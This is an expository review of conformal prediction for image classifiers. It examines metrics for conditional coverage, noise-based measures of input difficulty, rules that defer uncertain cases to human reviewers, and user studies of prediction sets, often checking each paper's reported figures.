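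Scores like these appear in recent ImageNet results. *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* (Jang and Lee, 2026) uses a variant called ESCV, which groups sets by their exact size instead of by ranges. The paper reports the median ESCV over 100 runs for each combination of six methods and nine networks. At α = 0.20, eight of the 54 medians were exactly 0.800, so in at least half of those runs some set size had zero coverage. Another 16 were 0.200, the gap when every set of some size contains the true label, and eight were 0.300, the gap when a size has only two sets and one of them contains the true label. Most of these scores therefore probably depended on a few images.

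Liu and colleagues deal with the problem by dropping any group that holds less than 1/200 of the test cases, or 100 of 20,000 images. With this filter, their adapter reduced the average SSCV of APS on ImageNet from 6.5 percentage points to 4.4 at α = 0.10. Coverage became more even across set sizes but not across classes, where the average gap stayed at 6.6 points.

Dropping small groups can also hide real failures. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) tested two versions of RAPS on 17,778 images of organs. Each version returned only ten sets with more than one label, and the true label was in six of the ten for one version and four for the other. If true coverage were 90%, six or fewer out of ten would occur only about 1% of the time. The filter would drop both groups and hide the evidence that these versions could hardly express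 uncertainty. Another version returned 1,244 sets with more than one label and kept coverage at 94% or more in every group.

*Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (2026) suggests a less drastic remedy, which is to weight each group by its number of cases. The paper's own score had this problem with empty sets because it weighted the gaps of all size groups equally. With one group of empty sets and one of almost always correct sets, the average was close to 0.50, no matter how few sets were empty. In the table of 1,000 photographs, the weighted average gap is 0.038, and adding the seven-label set raises it only to 0.039. However, weighting by group size also means that a serious failure in a small group barely affects the score.

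The lowest coverage among several groups can fall below the target by chance, even when the groups are moderately large. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025), which introduced EPICSCORE, reports the lowest coverage among 15 size groups, with a target of 80%. It was 55.3% for APS and 73.4% for EPICSCORE. If each group had 50 cases and a true coverage of exactly 80%, the lowest of the 15 would typically be about 70%. A score somewhat below the target is therefore weak evidence of uneven coverage, though a score as low as that of APS is harder to explain by chance.

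### Difficulty as the rank of the true label

A test of whether set sizes adapt to difficulty must use a measure of difficulty other than set size, or it would compare set size with itself. Many researchers, including Akhavan Attar and colleagues, use the rank of the true label among the softmax probabilities. An input has difficulty 1 if the true label has the highest probability, 2 if it has the second highest, and so on.

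This measure has only a few useful levels because the true label ranks first whenever the classifier is right. With 80% accuracy, 80% of inputs have difficulty 1. If an evaluator sorts the inputs by rank and splits them into ten equal groups, eight groups contain only inputs of difficulty 1. Using one group per rank instead produces one huge group and many tiny ones.

Rank also ignores how close the top probabilities were. In the earlier table of four fox squirrel photographs, the clear, tied and diffuse ones all have difficulty 1, because fox squirrel has the highest probability in each. Their LAC sets at a cutoff of 0.20 have one, two and three labels, respectively. The confidently wrong photograph has difficulty 2 and a single-label set. By rank, the hardest photograph has one of the smallest sets, and the other three have sets of different sizes despite being equally difficult.

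The true label's rank is even less suitable for testing coverage. Suppose an input's two labels have true probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and the set contains only the more probable one. Coverage for that input is exactly 90%, but it is 100% when the true label ranks first and 0% when it ranks second. Even a method with perfect conditional coverage can therefore fail a test for equal coverage at every rank, because the true label's rank isn't known in advance.

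### Difficulty from the stability of predictions

Jang and Lee wanted a measure of difficulty that varies smoothly, so that they could form groups of equal size. They add a little random noise to a picture and check how much the classifier's output changes. For a picture x and L noisy copies,

ease(x) = average over the L copies of sim(f(x), f(noisy copy)),

where f is the classifier's output and sim is a similarity such as the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. Difficulty is one minus ease. If noise changes two probabilities from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.80 and 0.20, the cosine similarity is 0.99. If it changes them from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.30 and 0.70, the similarity is 0.84, so the second picture counts as harder.

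They sort the test pictures by ease and cut the list into equal groups, usually 50. With 20,000 pictures, each group has 400. They then calculate two metrics:

- T-CV, for the coverage test, is the largest gap between any group's coverage and the target.
- T-SS, for the size test, measures how closely the groups' average set sizes follow a straight line when plotted against the average rank of their true labels. It is the R² of that line, the share of the variation in size that the line explains, with a minus sign if the line slopes down.

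Averaging makes rank more useful, because a group in which 70% of the true labels rank first has a different average from one in which 95% do. But the average is sensitive to extremes. In a group of 400 pictures, one whose true label ranks 401st instead of first raises the average by 1.

The table shows how T-SS works with three groups whose average ranks are 1, 2 and 3.

| Average set sizes | T-SS |
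|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 0.75 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −1.00 |

Set sizes can get a perfect score by rising in a straight line with difficulty, even if they rise very little. Sizes of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 would get a perfect score but give a user little warning about the hardest group. Sizes of 1, 1 and 4 would score lower, even though they would give a clear warning.

### How well T-SS tracks the property it is meant to measure

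To check T-SS, Jang and Lee drew 2,000 ImageNet pictures, repeatedly compared random groups of 100, and recorded how often the harder group had the larger average set. They repeated this for 1,000 draws and correlated the resulting rate with five metrics: T-SS, SSCV, ESCV, Deficit and Excess. Deficit is the number of labels a set would need to add to reach the true label, and Excess is the number it could drop without losing the true label.

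Across nine networks and four scores, T-SS had the strongest correlation in 24 of 36 comparisons. In the other 12, Deficit had the strongest correlation and T-SS the second strongest. SSCV's correlations were weak, between −0.20 and 0.14.

The comparison favours T-SS because T-SS is built from set size and difficulty, the two quantities the property concerns. SSCV measures coverage, so its weak correlations mostly confirm that the size test and the coverage test are different. Each correlation also comes from one network and one score, with only the sample of pictures changing. The experiment therefore shows that T-SS responds to differences between samples, but not that it ranks different methods correctly.

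### A separate threshold for each level of difficulty

Jang and Lee also use noise to build sets. They sort the calibration pictures by ease, divide them into groups, and calibrate a threshold for each group. A new picture gets the threshold of the group that matches its ease. If they choose the group boundaries with separate data, coverage meets the target within every group, on average over calibration sets.

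In the earlier example, LAC with a cutoff of 0.40 covers only half of the hard inputs, whose labels have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. If noise separated the hard inputs from the easy ones, a cutoff of 0.15 for the hard group would give each of its inputs three labels and cover 90% of them. The easy inputs would keep their single labels.

The table compares this version of LAC, called O-LAC, with the ordinary scores at α = 0.10. The figures are averages over nine ImageNet networks. O-SAPS is SAPS with group thresholds.

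| Method | Average set size | T-CV (lower is better) | T-SS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 1.47 | 0.304 | 0.543 |
| APS | 15.43 | 0.065 | 0.640 |
| RAPS | 2.62 | 0.155 | 0.616 |
| SAPS | 1.99 | 0.148 | 0.673 |
| O-LAC | 2.39 | 0.050 | 0.737 |
| O-SAPS | 3.38 | 0.045 | 0.720 |

At this target, a gap above 0.10 can only mean too little coverage, so LAC's worst group had about 60% coverage on average. For ViT-L-16, one of the more accurate networks, LAC's worst-group coverage was only 44%. APS kept coverage much more even, but its sets were ten times as large. O-LAC did slightly better than APS, and its sets averaged 2.39 labels.

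Even if every group's true coverage were 90%, T-CV would be about 0.04 by chance, because each group has only 400 pictures and the metric takes the worst of 50 groups. O-LAC and O-SAPS are both close to that value, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

O-LAC's good results on T-CV and T-SS partly reflect how it was designed and tuned. It evens out coverage across groups sorted by noise, and T-CV measures how even that coverage is. Jang and Lee also chose its settings to maximise T-SS. SSCV doesn't rely on noise, and O-LAC had a lower SSCV than APS on eight of the nine networks at α = 0.20. This gives O-LAC some support, though SSCV has the weaknesses already described.

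One of those weaknesses is clearest for LAC at α = 0.20. With the ViT-H-14 network, LAC had an almost perfect SSCV of 0.001, but its T-CV was 0.790, meaning that coverage in the worst group was about 1%. The sets averaged 0.85 labels, so nearly all had one label or none. Ranges like those in the RAPS paper put all such sets in one group, whose coverage has to be close to the overall 80%. T-SS was −0.581 because the hardest pictures tended to get empty sets.

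T-SS scores are comparable only between methods that use the same network. O-LAC's score at α = 0.10 was 0.926 with ResNet18 (69.9% accurate) and 0.627 with ViT-H-14 (88.5% accurate). Jang and Lee suggest that an accurate network ranks the true label first so often that the groups' average ranks hardly differ, which leaves little variation for set size to reflect.

Splitting the calibration data can also make the groups too small. When Jang and Lee used group thresholds in predicting eyesight from photographs of the retina, small groups led to overly wide intervals and coverage above the target. The interval widths followed the prediction errors more closely than with other methods, but coverage was no more even.

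### Whether noise stability is a fair measure of difficulty

Noise stability is related to classifier errors. In the four networks that Jang and Lee plotted, the average rank of the true label generally moved closer to first as ease rose. The measure doesn't require labels, so a deployed system can calculate it for a new picture, though it has to run the classifier on several noisy copies. Changing the number of copies or also varying brightness, contrast and saturation made little difference to the results.

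But the classifier's prediction for a hard picture can be stable under noise. If the classifier gives "marmot" a probability of 0.91 for a photograph of a fox squirrel, and still does after a little noise is added, the photograph counts as easy. The classifier would get most pictures in that group right, so a few such errors would hardly lower the group's coverage, and T-CV would not reveal them.

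Ambiguous pictures can be stable too. If a photograph is so dark that nobody could tell a squirrel from a marmot, a good classifier might give each a probability near 0.50 with or without noise. The picture would then count as easy, and under T-SS its two-label set would count as too large. Noise stability therefore measures how sensitive the classifier is to small changes, which only partly overlaps with ambiguity. A separate test is needed to check whether set size follows disagreement among annotators.

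The difficulty measure is also specific to one classifier. Training a network on noisy pictures could make its outputs more stable and change which pictures count as hard, even if people found them no easier. The measure can still be used to test whether set sizes reflect the classifier's own reliability, but it doesn't rank how hard the pictures are in general.

An evaluator could also sort pictures into equal groups by other signals, such as top probability or negative free energy. Top probability requires no noisy copies, and Akhavan Attar and colleagues found that negative free energy tends to fall as the rank of the true label rises. A method that spreads coverage evenly across groups formed by one signal may not do so across groups formed by another, so an evaluator learns more by using several.

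*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) divides pictures into bands of confidence, then splits each band into equal groups by trust score, which compares a picture's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. The final score is the average coverage gap over all the groups. A fox squirrel confidently misclassified as a marmot would be in the top confidence band, but if it lies closer to the training pictures of fox squirrels than to those of marmots, it would be grouped with other pictures whose confident labels are suspect.

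## Rules that send cases to a person by set size

Set sizes that track difficulty help with deferral only if a rule uses them to decide which cases to defer. One such rule, from *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, defers cases whose sets are empty or exceed a limit on useful size. How well such a rule works depends on what a review costs, who receives the case, and how many cases that person can handle.

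### Deferring every set without exactly one label

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tests the strictest limit, one label, on 15 public two-class datasets. They cover areas such as credit default, card fraud, breast screening, hospital readmission and failures in truck air-pressure systems. The positive class is always the rarer one, making up from 0.17% of cases (card fraud) to 30% (bad loans).

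The rule needs a classifier's probabilities, labelled calibration cases and an error level, which was 0.10. A false positive costs 1, a false negative costs 10, and a review costs between 0.1 and 5. The procedure has four steps:

1. Calibrate a separate LAC threshold for each class, using only the calibration cases of that class.
2. Build the prediction set for a new case.
3. If the set has one label, act on it without a review.
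4. If the set has both labels or none, send the case to a person.

The separate thresholds improve coverage of the rare class. On average, the sets contained the true label for 92.2% of positive cases with separate thresholds, compared with 30.5% with a common threshold.

The table gives averages over all datasets and classifiers. The tuned threshold never defers. It classifies a case as positive when the predicted probability of that class exceeds 1/11, which is the best cutoff for these costs if the probabilities are right. The cost-controlled version of the conformal rule uses larger sets.

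| Rule | Positive cases covered | Cases deferred | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned threshold | 80.0% | 0% | 0.340 |
| Sets with one common threshold | 30.5% | 12.5% | 0.413 |
| Sets with class thresholds | 92.2% | 38.3% | 0.143 |
| Cost-controlled version | 97.7% | 71.9% | 0.021 |

The last column seems to leave out the cost of reviews, since deferring 71.9% of cases at 0.5 per review would alone cost 0.36 per case. Singh and colleagues separately report average costs at that review price of 0.313 for the cost-controlled rule, 0.510 for the tuned threshold and 0.682 for a plain cutoff at 0.5. The cost-controlled rule would then cost 39% less than the tuned threshold. But adding reviews to the table's figures gives about 0.38 for the cost-controlled rule, 0.33 for the plain class-threshold sets and 0.34 for the tuned threshold. On those figures, the cost-controlled rule costs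 more than the tuned threshold, and the class-threshold sets cost roughly the same.

The costs also limit how much a review can be worth. A system could keep all its single-label answers and flag every other case as positive, which costs at most 1 per case in false alarms, so a review that costs more than 1 is not worthwhile here. Yet Singh and colleagues report that the highest review cost at which deferral is worthwhile rises from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a false negative rises from 5 to 50. The 4.35 figure probably means that the tuned threshold did badly, for instance because the probabilities were miscalibrated.

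A fairer comparison would use a rule with two cutoffs chosen directly from the costs. If p is the probability of a positive, clearing the case costs 10p on average and flagging it costs 1 − p. If a review costs 0.5, it has the lowest expected cost when p is between 0.05 and 0.50. The conformal rule also amounts to two cutoffs on p, but the error level determines them, not the costs. The confidence-based rule in the benchmark used the top probability, which is 70% whether the chance of fraud is 30% or 70%. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the savings came from conformal prediction or just from treating the two classes differently.

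At a review price of 0.5, the reported saving over the tuned threshold was 13.6% for credit default and 65.3% for truck failures, where 34.1% of cases went to technicians. If that is a share of all cases, the reviews alone would cost 0.17 per case. Ignoring every failure would also cost 0.17 per case, since 1.7% of the cases are failures and each missed one costs 10.

These calculations assume that the reviewer is always right. Singh and colleagues found that the savings remained if reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time. They also point out that a backlog grows without limit if cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. If 100 cases arrive an hour and each reviewer handles ten an hour, deferring 38.3% of cases takes at least four reviewers, and deferring 71.9% takes at least eight.

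With a weak classifier, the rule can defer most cases and still leave unreliable answers. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used recordings of the uterus's electrical activity to predict preterm births. Coverage was close to 90%, but 72.7% of the sets contained both outcomes. Those sets always include the correct outcome, so all the misses were among the 27.3% with one label. If coverage was exactly 90%, about 37% of the single-label answers were wrong.

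### Choosing an expert by the labels in the set

When several experts are available, the labels in a set can help decide who should get the case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) proposed a method that requires no training beyond the original classifier. It needs a calibrated classifier and each expert's past answers, along with the correct labels.

1. Build the prediction set. If it has one label, accept it.
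2. If it has several, go through each expert's past cases and keep those where both the correct label and the expert's answer are in the set.
3. Calculate the share of these cases that the expert got right. Bary and colleagues call this the expert's segregativity.
4. Send the case to the expert with the highest share. Break ties by overall accuracy or by cost.

Empty sets have opposite causes under different scores. With LAC, the method therefore sends the case to the expert with the best overall accuracy, while with APS or RAPS it accepts the classifier's top label.

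Suppose a museum has tested three zoologists on 100 photographs, 20 of each of five animals. A classifier then produces a prediction set for a new photograph that contains fox squirrel and marmot. Only the 40 test photographs of those two animals matter.

| Zoologist | Right out of all 100 | Right out of the 40 | Answers in the set, out of the 40 | Segregativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 29 | 40 | 29/40 = 0.73 |
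| B | 70 | 37 | 38 | 37/38 = 0.97 |
| C | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

If only A and B are available, the method sensibly picks B, who is worse overall but much better at telling these two animals apart. If C is also available, the method picks C, even though C called 30 of the 40 animals something outside the set, because step 2 leaves those errors out of the calculation. Requiring experts to choose from the set would reduce the problem, but the museum would then want to test them under the same restriction.

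Bary and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H and on HAM10000, a collection of 10,000 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. They chose the score and error level that gave the highest accuracy on separate data. The table compares their method with Verma and colleagues' version of learning to defer, in which a model learns from experts' answers when to pass a case on and to whom. Both methods start from the same trained classifier.

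| Data and network | Classifier alone | Conformal method | Sent to experts | Learned deferral | Sent to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-18 | 91.7% | 99.2% | 49% | 99.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10H, VGG-11 | 91.4% | 99.5% | 61% | 99.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10H, DenseNet-161 | 93.2% | 99.3% | 64% | 99.6% | 100% |
| HAM10000, ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 89.6% | 39% | 89.2% | 15% |
| HAM10000, VGG-11 | 81.7% | 90.0% | 37% | 90.2% | 12% |
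| HAM10000, DenseNet-161 | 83.9% | 90.8% | 32% | 90.2% | 7% |

On HAM10000, the combination was more accurate than either the classifier or any single expert, the best of whom was right 80.6% of the time. But learned deferral was about as accurate with less than half the expert work. Bary and colleagues attribute this to its extra training, which improved the classifier itself by four to five percentage points. On CIFAR-10H, the conformal method considerably reduced expert work and slightly lowered accuracy.

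Its clearest advantage is that it needs few expert labels. It used 1,500 per expert on CIFAR-10H, while learned deferral used 50,000. Bary and colleagues estimate that learned deferral needs at least 17,196 labels per expert to become reliably better, which gives their headline saving of 91.3%. That estimate is for the version that trains its classifier from scratch. For the version in the table, the estimate is 11,407, a saving of 87%.

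The experts were partly or wholly simulated. HAM10000 has no record of individual experts' answers, so Bary and colleagues created nine synthetic experts. For the CIFAR-10 training images, they generated answers from the rates at which participants had confused the classes. An expert simulated this way is as likely to be wrong about a clear picture of a cat as about a blurred one. Real experts may find the deferred cases harder than their average accuracy suggests. The method itself assumes that an expert is equally skilled on all cases of a class, as they acknowledge.

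A system can also consult several experts about the same case. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, select a group using the prediction set and each expert's record of confusing the labels in it. They drop experts whose first answer is outside the set and typically combine the remaining experts' answers by majority vote. The selection requires the experts' first answers, so it can improve accuracy but doesn't save them work.

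### Deferring before building the sets

An older design, D-CP, instead decides which cases to defer before it builds any sets. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) proposed it in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* because large sets can be unhelpful. With one CIFAR-100 network, APS returned more than 15 labels for 20% of the images. The researchers considered deferring the cases with the largest sets, but objected that the expert might do poorly on those cases and that deferring them this way would break the coverage guarantee.

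D-CP needs training data with both correct labels and expert answers, a calibration set and an error level.

1. Train the classifier with one extra output, which means "defer". The training rewards this output on cases that the expert gets right, and a weight controls how often the classifier uses it.
2. Remove every calibration case that the classifier would defer.
3. Calculate the conformal threshold from the remaining calibration cases.
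4. For a new case, check the "defer" output first. If it is the largest, the person gets the case without any suggestions. Otherwise the person gets a prediction set.

Babbar and colleagues illustrate how deferral affects set size with four overlapping clusters of points, one for each class. They built LAC sets at α = 0.05, then deferred the 15% of points with the lowest true-class probabilities and recalibrated. For one remaining point, the set shrank from three labels to one, although the classifier had not changed.

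The sets shrink because the cutoff changes. With 100 calibration points, the LAC cutoff at α = 0.05 is the fifth-lowest true-class probability. After the 15 lowest are removed, the cutoff is the fourth-lowest of the remaining 85, which was originally the 19th-lowest. If this raises the cutoff from 0.12 to 0.45, the set for a point with probabilities of 0.62, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.04 goes from three labels to one.

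Nobody could use this exact rule in practice, because it requires the true labels of the cases it defers. D-CP therefore learns its policy from the expert's past answers. Babbar and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.10 with a simulated expert who was right 70% of the time. Without deferral, the average set size was 3.26 labels with LAC and 3.75 with RAPS. When D-CP deferred 20% of the images, the averages for the rest were 2.07 and 2.36. Deferral also raised the whole system's accuracy from 65.2% to 72.3%, counting the classifier's top label as the answer for each image that was not deferred.

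They also offer a proof that the remaining sets contain fewer wrong labels on average if the classifier's average loss is lower on the remaining cases. The proof assumes that a higher average true-class probability implies a higher cutoff, which isn't always true. Suppose 9 of 100 calibration cases have a true-class probability of 0.05, 41 have 0.50 and 50 have 0.95. At α = 0.10, the cutoff is 0.50. If the expert is good at the middle group and takes all 41, the average rises from 0.68 to 0.81, but the cutoff falls to 0.05, so the remaining sets can only stay the same or grow. Sets shrink reliably when the policy removes the cases that are hardest for the classifier, but a policy based on the expert's strengths may remove others.

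Babbar and colleagues also tested D-CP with people. The paper describes studies with 30, 60 and 20 participants, although its abstract gives a total of 120. In the first study, participants classified 18 CIFAR-100 images and saw either the network's top label or a RAPS set. Accuracy was 76% in both groups, but people who saw the sets rated the suggestions as more useful and trusted the network more.

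The study of D-CP split 60 people into two groups and showed each group 15 images. The first group saw a RAPS set for every image. The second saw smaller sets for 12 images and, for the remaining three, a message that the classifier's prediction was uncertain and the decision was theirs.

| Measure | RAPS sets for all images | D-CP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 15 images | 67% | 76% |
| Accuracy, the 12 images not deferred | 81% | 88% |
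| Usefulness of suggestions, out of 10 | 6.32 | 7.93 |
| Trust in the model, out of 10 | 6.87 | 8.00 |

The difference was statistically significant over all the images (p = 0.002) but borderline on the 12 (p = 0.058). On the three deferred images, the averages imply that people with D-CP were right only about 28% of the time. People who saw RAPS sets for those images did worse, and 93% of their answers were wrong labels from the set.

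The choice of images favoured D-CP. The researchers chose the 12 images from those where the D-CP set was smaller than the RAPS set and both contained the true label, and the other three because the RAPS set left out the true label. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that people do better with a short list than a long one when both contain the true label, and better with no list than with one that omits it. A test of D-CP as a whole would use a random sample of images, including those where D-CP defers unnecessarily or shows a set without the true label. It would also include a group whose deferrals depended on set size.

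### Fitting the rule to a review capacity

Most reviewers have a fixed amount of time. Suppose the museum has 1,000 photographs with five possible labels, and its zoologist can check 150 of them. LAC at α = 0.10 has a cutoff of 0.20 and gives these sets:

| Labels in the set | Photographs | Running total from the largest sets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 80 | 110 |
| 2 | 270 | 380 |
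| 1 | 620 | 1,000 |

Sending a person every photograph whose set has three or more labels fills 110 of the 150 places. The other 40 have to come from the 270 photographs with two labels, and set size can't be used to choose among them.

The museum could break the tie by sending the 40 tied photographs with the lowest top probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are well calibrated, and the top probability averages 0.45 for those 40 and 0.62 for all 270. The classifier's top label is then wrong for about 40 × 0.55 = 22 of the 40, compared with about 40 × 0.38 = 15 if the museum picked 40 of the 270 at random. A calibrated top probability is the chance that the top label is right, so ignoring set size and sending the 150 photographs with the lowest top probabilities would catch at least as many errors on average as using set size with this tie-break.

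Singh and colleagues suggest changing α instead, so that the number of deferred cases fits the capacity. For the same photographs, the numbers might be:

| α | Cutoff | Empty | One label | Two or more | Sent to the zoologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 620 | 380 | 380 |
| 0.13 | 0.27 | 3 | 747 | 250 | 253 |
| 0.17 | 0.33 | 12 | 850 | 138 | 150 |
| 0.26 | 0.45 | 95 | 875 | 30 | 125 |
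| 0.32 | 0.55 | 200 | 800 | 0 | 200 |

At α = 0.17, deferring every photograph whose set doesn't have exactly one label sends the zoologist 138 photographs, exactly as many as there is time to review. A LAC set has two or more labels when the second-largest probability reaches the cutoff, so the rule selects the same photographs as ranking them all by second-largest probability and taking the top 138.

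The higher α lowers coverage, so the sets miss the true label 17% of the time instead of 10%. Adjusting α also can't match the workload to every reviewer's capacity. Beyond some point, raising α produces so many empty sets that the workload grows again, and none of the levels in the table would suit a zoologist with time for only 100 photographs.

The number of deferrals also varies from batch to batch when α is fixed. If 15% of photographs qualify for deferral on average, a batch of 1,000 will usually have between about 128 and 172, so about half the time there would be more than the 150 the zoologist can review. Adjusting α after looking at each batch would keep the workload constant, but the usual coverage guarantee requires choosing α in advance. Ranking the photographs always fills exactly 150 places. The simplest solution is to keep the α that gives the desired coverage and use top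 probability to break ties or to rank all the photographs.

### Recalibrating on the cases that remain

The 850 photographs that the zoologist doesn't check aren't a random sample, so their sets aren't guaranteed to have 90% coverage. Suppose the museum chose its original threshold using 999 labelled photographs, and the sets for 99 of them missed the true label. The same deferral rule would send 150 of the 999 to the zoologist and keep 849. If only 4 of the 99 misses were among the 150, the other 95 would be among the 849, a miss rate of 11.2%.

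To restore 90% coverage, the museum discards the 150 photographs and recalibrates with the 849. The new threshold is the score in position ⌈850 × 0.90⌉ = 765. The old threshold was in position 754 among these photographs, so the new one is 11 places higher and allows more labels. The counting argument behind the original guarantee applies again because a new photograph that passes the rule is exchangeable with the calibration photographs that passed it.

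Deferral can also push coverage above the target. In Babbar and colleagues' toy example, the deferred points had the lowest true-class probabilities and included all the misses, the points whose sets left out the true label. With the old cutoff, the remaining sets would have contained the true label almost every time and been larger than necessary. Recalibration made them smaller, which brought coverage back to 95%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* likewise found that single-label sets had more than the target coverage. Whether coverage rises or falls depends on whether the rule removes mostly misses or mostly hits, which users can't know without checking labelled cases.

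Prediction sets selected by size can miss the true label far more often than intended. *Confidence on the Focal* cites Jin and Candès's earlier analysis of drug candidates, which was calibrated for a miss rate of 1%. More than 30% of the sets that contained only the label "active" were wrong. The paper also tested a hospital rule that accepts a predicted length of stay in intensive care if the interval is at most five days wide. The accepted intervals contained the true length of stay less often than intended. Recalibration widened them and restored the target coverage.

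The filter has to match the deferral rule. If the museum always sends the 150 photographs with the lowest top probabilities, it finds the highest top probability among those 150 and keeps the calibration photographs above that value. *Confidence on the Focal* proves that this gives the target coverage if no two photographs have the same ranking score, a condition that set size alone would not meet.

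Filtering the calibration cases by set size is not strictly valid, because the sizes depend on the first threshold, which was calculated from those cases' labels. *Confidence on the Focal* provides a correction that accounts for how the threshold would move if the new case swapped places with a calibration case. A simpler option is to use one group of labelled photographs to set the first threshold and another to set the second.

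Recalibration may also change the number of labels in some of the remaining sets, so a photograph that the museum kept because its set had one label may now have two. If the museum then deferred that photograph as well, it would change the selection and have to recalibrate again. It should therefore decide which photographs to defer using only the first sets, and show users only the second. Solomon and colleagues propose choosing the cases and sets jointly, which avoids this second stage. One version of their method, suited to cases that arrive one at a time, searches for a setting at which (1 + wrong sets kept)/(1 + sets kept) is at most α on the calibration data. With 849 sets kept and 84 of them wrong, this ratio is 85/850, or exactly 10%.

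Deferred calibration cases can't be used to set the second threshold. Babbar and colleagues note that deferring 20% of cases therefore requires a calibration set about 25% larger to keep coverage as stable as it would be without deferral. If a rule defers 71.9% of cases, as the cost-controlled rule did, the calibration set has to be about 3.6 times as large.

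## Whether people do better on the cases that large sets flag

Deferral helps only if the person who receives the flagged cases beats the classifier on them by enough to repay the effort. Let h be the share of flagged cases that the person gets right, and m the share for which the classifier's top label is right. If an error costs L and a review costs c, deferral pays when

(h − m) × L > c.

Large sets usually go with a low m, but h may be low on the same cases. Suppose the museum flags the 200 photographs with the largest sets, and the classifier is right on 55% of them. A zoologist who is right on 85% would add 60 correct labels. If the photographs are so dark that the zoologist is also right on only 55%, the museum gets 110 correct labels either way. At three minutes a photograph, it has paid for ten hours of work without increasing the number of correct labels. The zoologist and the classifier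 may be right about different photographs, but a rule that simply replaces the classifier's answer with the zoologist's can't take advantage of that.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, give a reason to expect this outcome in some settings. If a person has no information that the model lacks, and new cases resemble the training data, full automation should give the best decisions. A doctor who sees only the photograph that the model saw may have no extra information, unlike one who can examine the patient.

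### Conformal sets compared with fixed-size sets

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered trial, which means that they published their plan before collecting the data. They recruited 450 people online and gave each of them one of three tasks:

- naming an object photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds (20 classes)
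- choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment (10 classes)
- choosing what kind of thing a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to (20 classes)

For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a RAPS set. The researchers calibrated the RAPS sets to match the coverage of the three-label sets and told participants what that coverage was. The two kinds of set therefore differed mainly in size. RAPS sets were smaller on average, and their size varied with the model's uncertainty.

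The last two columns of the table give effect sizes. Each is the difference in average accuracy between two groups of people, divided by the typical spread of accuracy within a group.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Average RAPS size | RAPS over three labels | RAPS over no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

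All six differences were statistically significant. The sets had no consistent effect on speed.

This is good evidence that conformal sets help people more than fixed-size sets do, but it doesn't establish that people should have answered instead of the model. With RAPS sets, participants got 59.1% of the emotions right, about eight percentage points less than the model's top label. The model was also more accurate on names. People did better than the model only on objects, and they did so even without help.

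People were less accurate and slower on cases with larger sets. The same was true of people who had not seen the sets, so these cases were harder for people as well as for the model. The RAPS sets raised accuracy most when they contained a single label, but a rule that defers cases with large sets would not send single-label cases to a person. Cresswell and colleagues suggest using set size to show people where to focus. This would help only if extra attention made people more accurate, which the trial did not test.

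The analysis by set size was not preregistered. It also compares groups of people with one another, not with the model, so it shows that h falls as sets grow but not whether h falls faster or more slowly than m.

Cresswell and colleagues then repeated the emotion task with 50 new people and larger sets. They kept the model and the target coverage the same but raised the softmax temperature from 0.3 to 1.3, which increased the average set size from 2.49 labels to 2.77. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 59.1% with the smaller sets and 55.4% when every set had three labels. At any given set size, people did about equally well in both versions. The higher temperature produced fewer single-label sets, and people did best on those.

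In a made-up example where people are right 75% of the time with single-label sets and 50% with larger ones, cutting the share of single-label sets from 36% to 27% lowers overall accuracy from 59% to about 57%. But the measured difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

A poor model's suggestions can also make people perform worse. On objects that the model often got wrong, such as bandages and batteries, people with RAPS sets tended to do worse than people without help. When a system defers a case because the classifier seems unreliable, it may therefore be better to withhold the classifier's suggestions, as in Babbar and colleagues' study of D-CP.

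### People and a network on damaged photographs

Set size might be more useful when inputs are unlike the classifier's training data, because people may handle them better than the classifier does. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested this with 600 people in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Each person labelled 16 ImageNet photographs, using a search tool to choose from all thousand classes. Four photographs were ordinary, and the other twelve had severe artificial blur, snow or frost.

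A quarter of the participants had no help. The others saw the network's top label, its ten most probable labels, or a RAPS set calibrated for 95% coverage. Only the first two displays included softmax probabilities, so the RAPS display differed from them in more than the number of labels.

The researchers called a photograph hard if its true-class probability was below about 0.49. Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, reports in a blog post that the sets averaged about 11 labels for easy ordinary photographs, 30 for hard ordinary ones, 17 for easy damaged ones and 61 for hard damaged ones.

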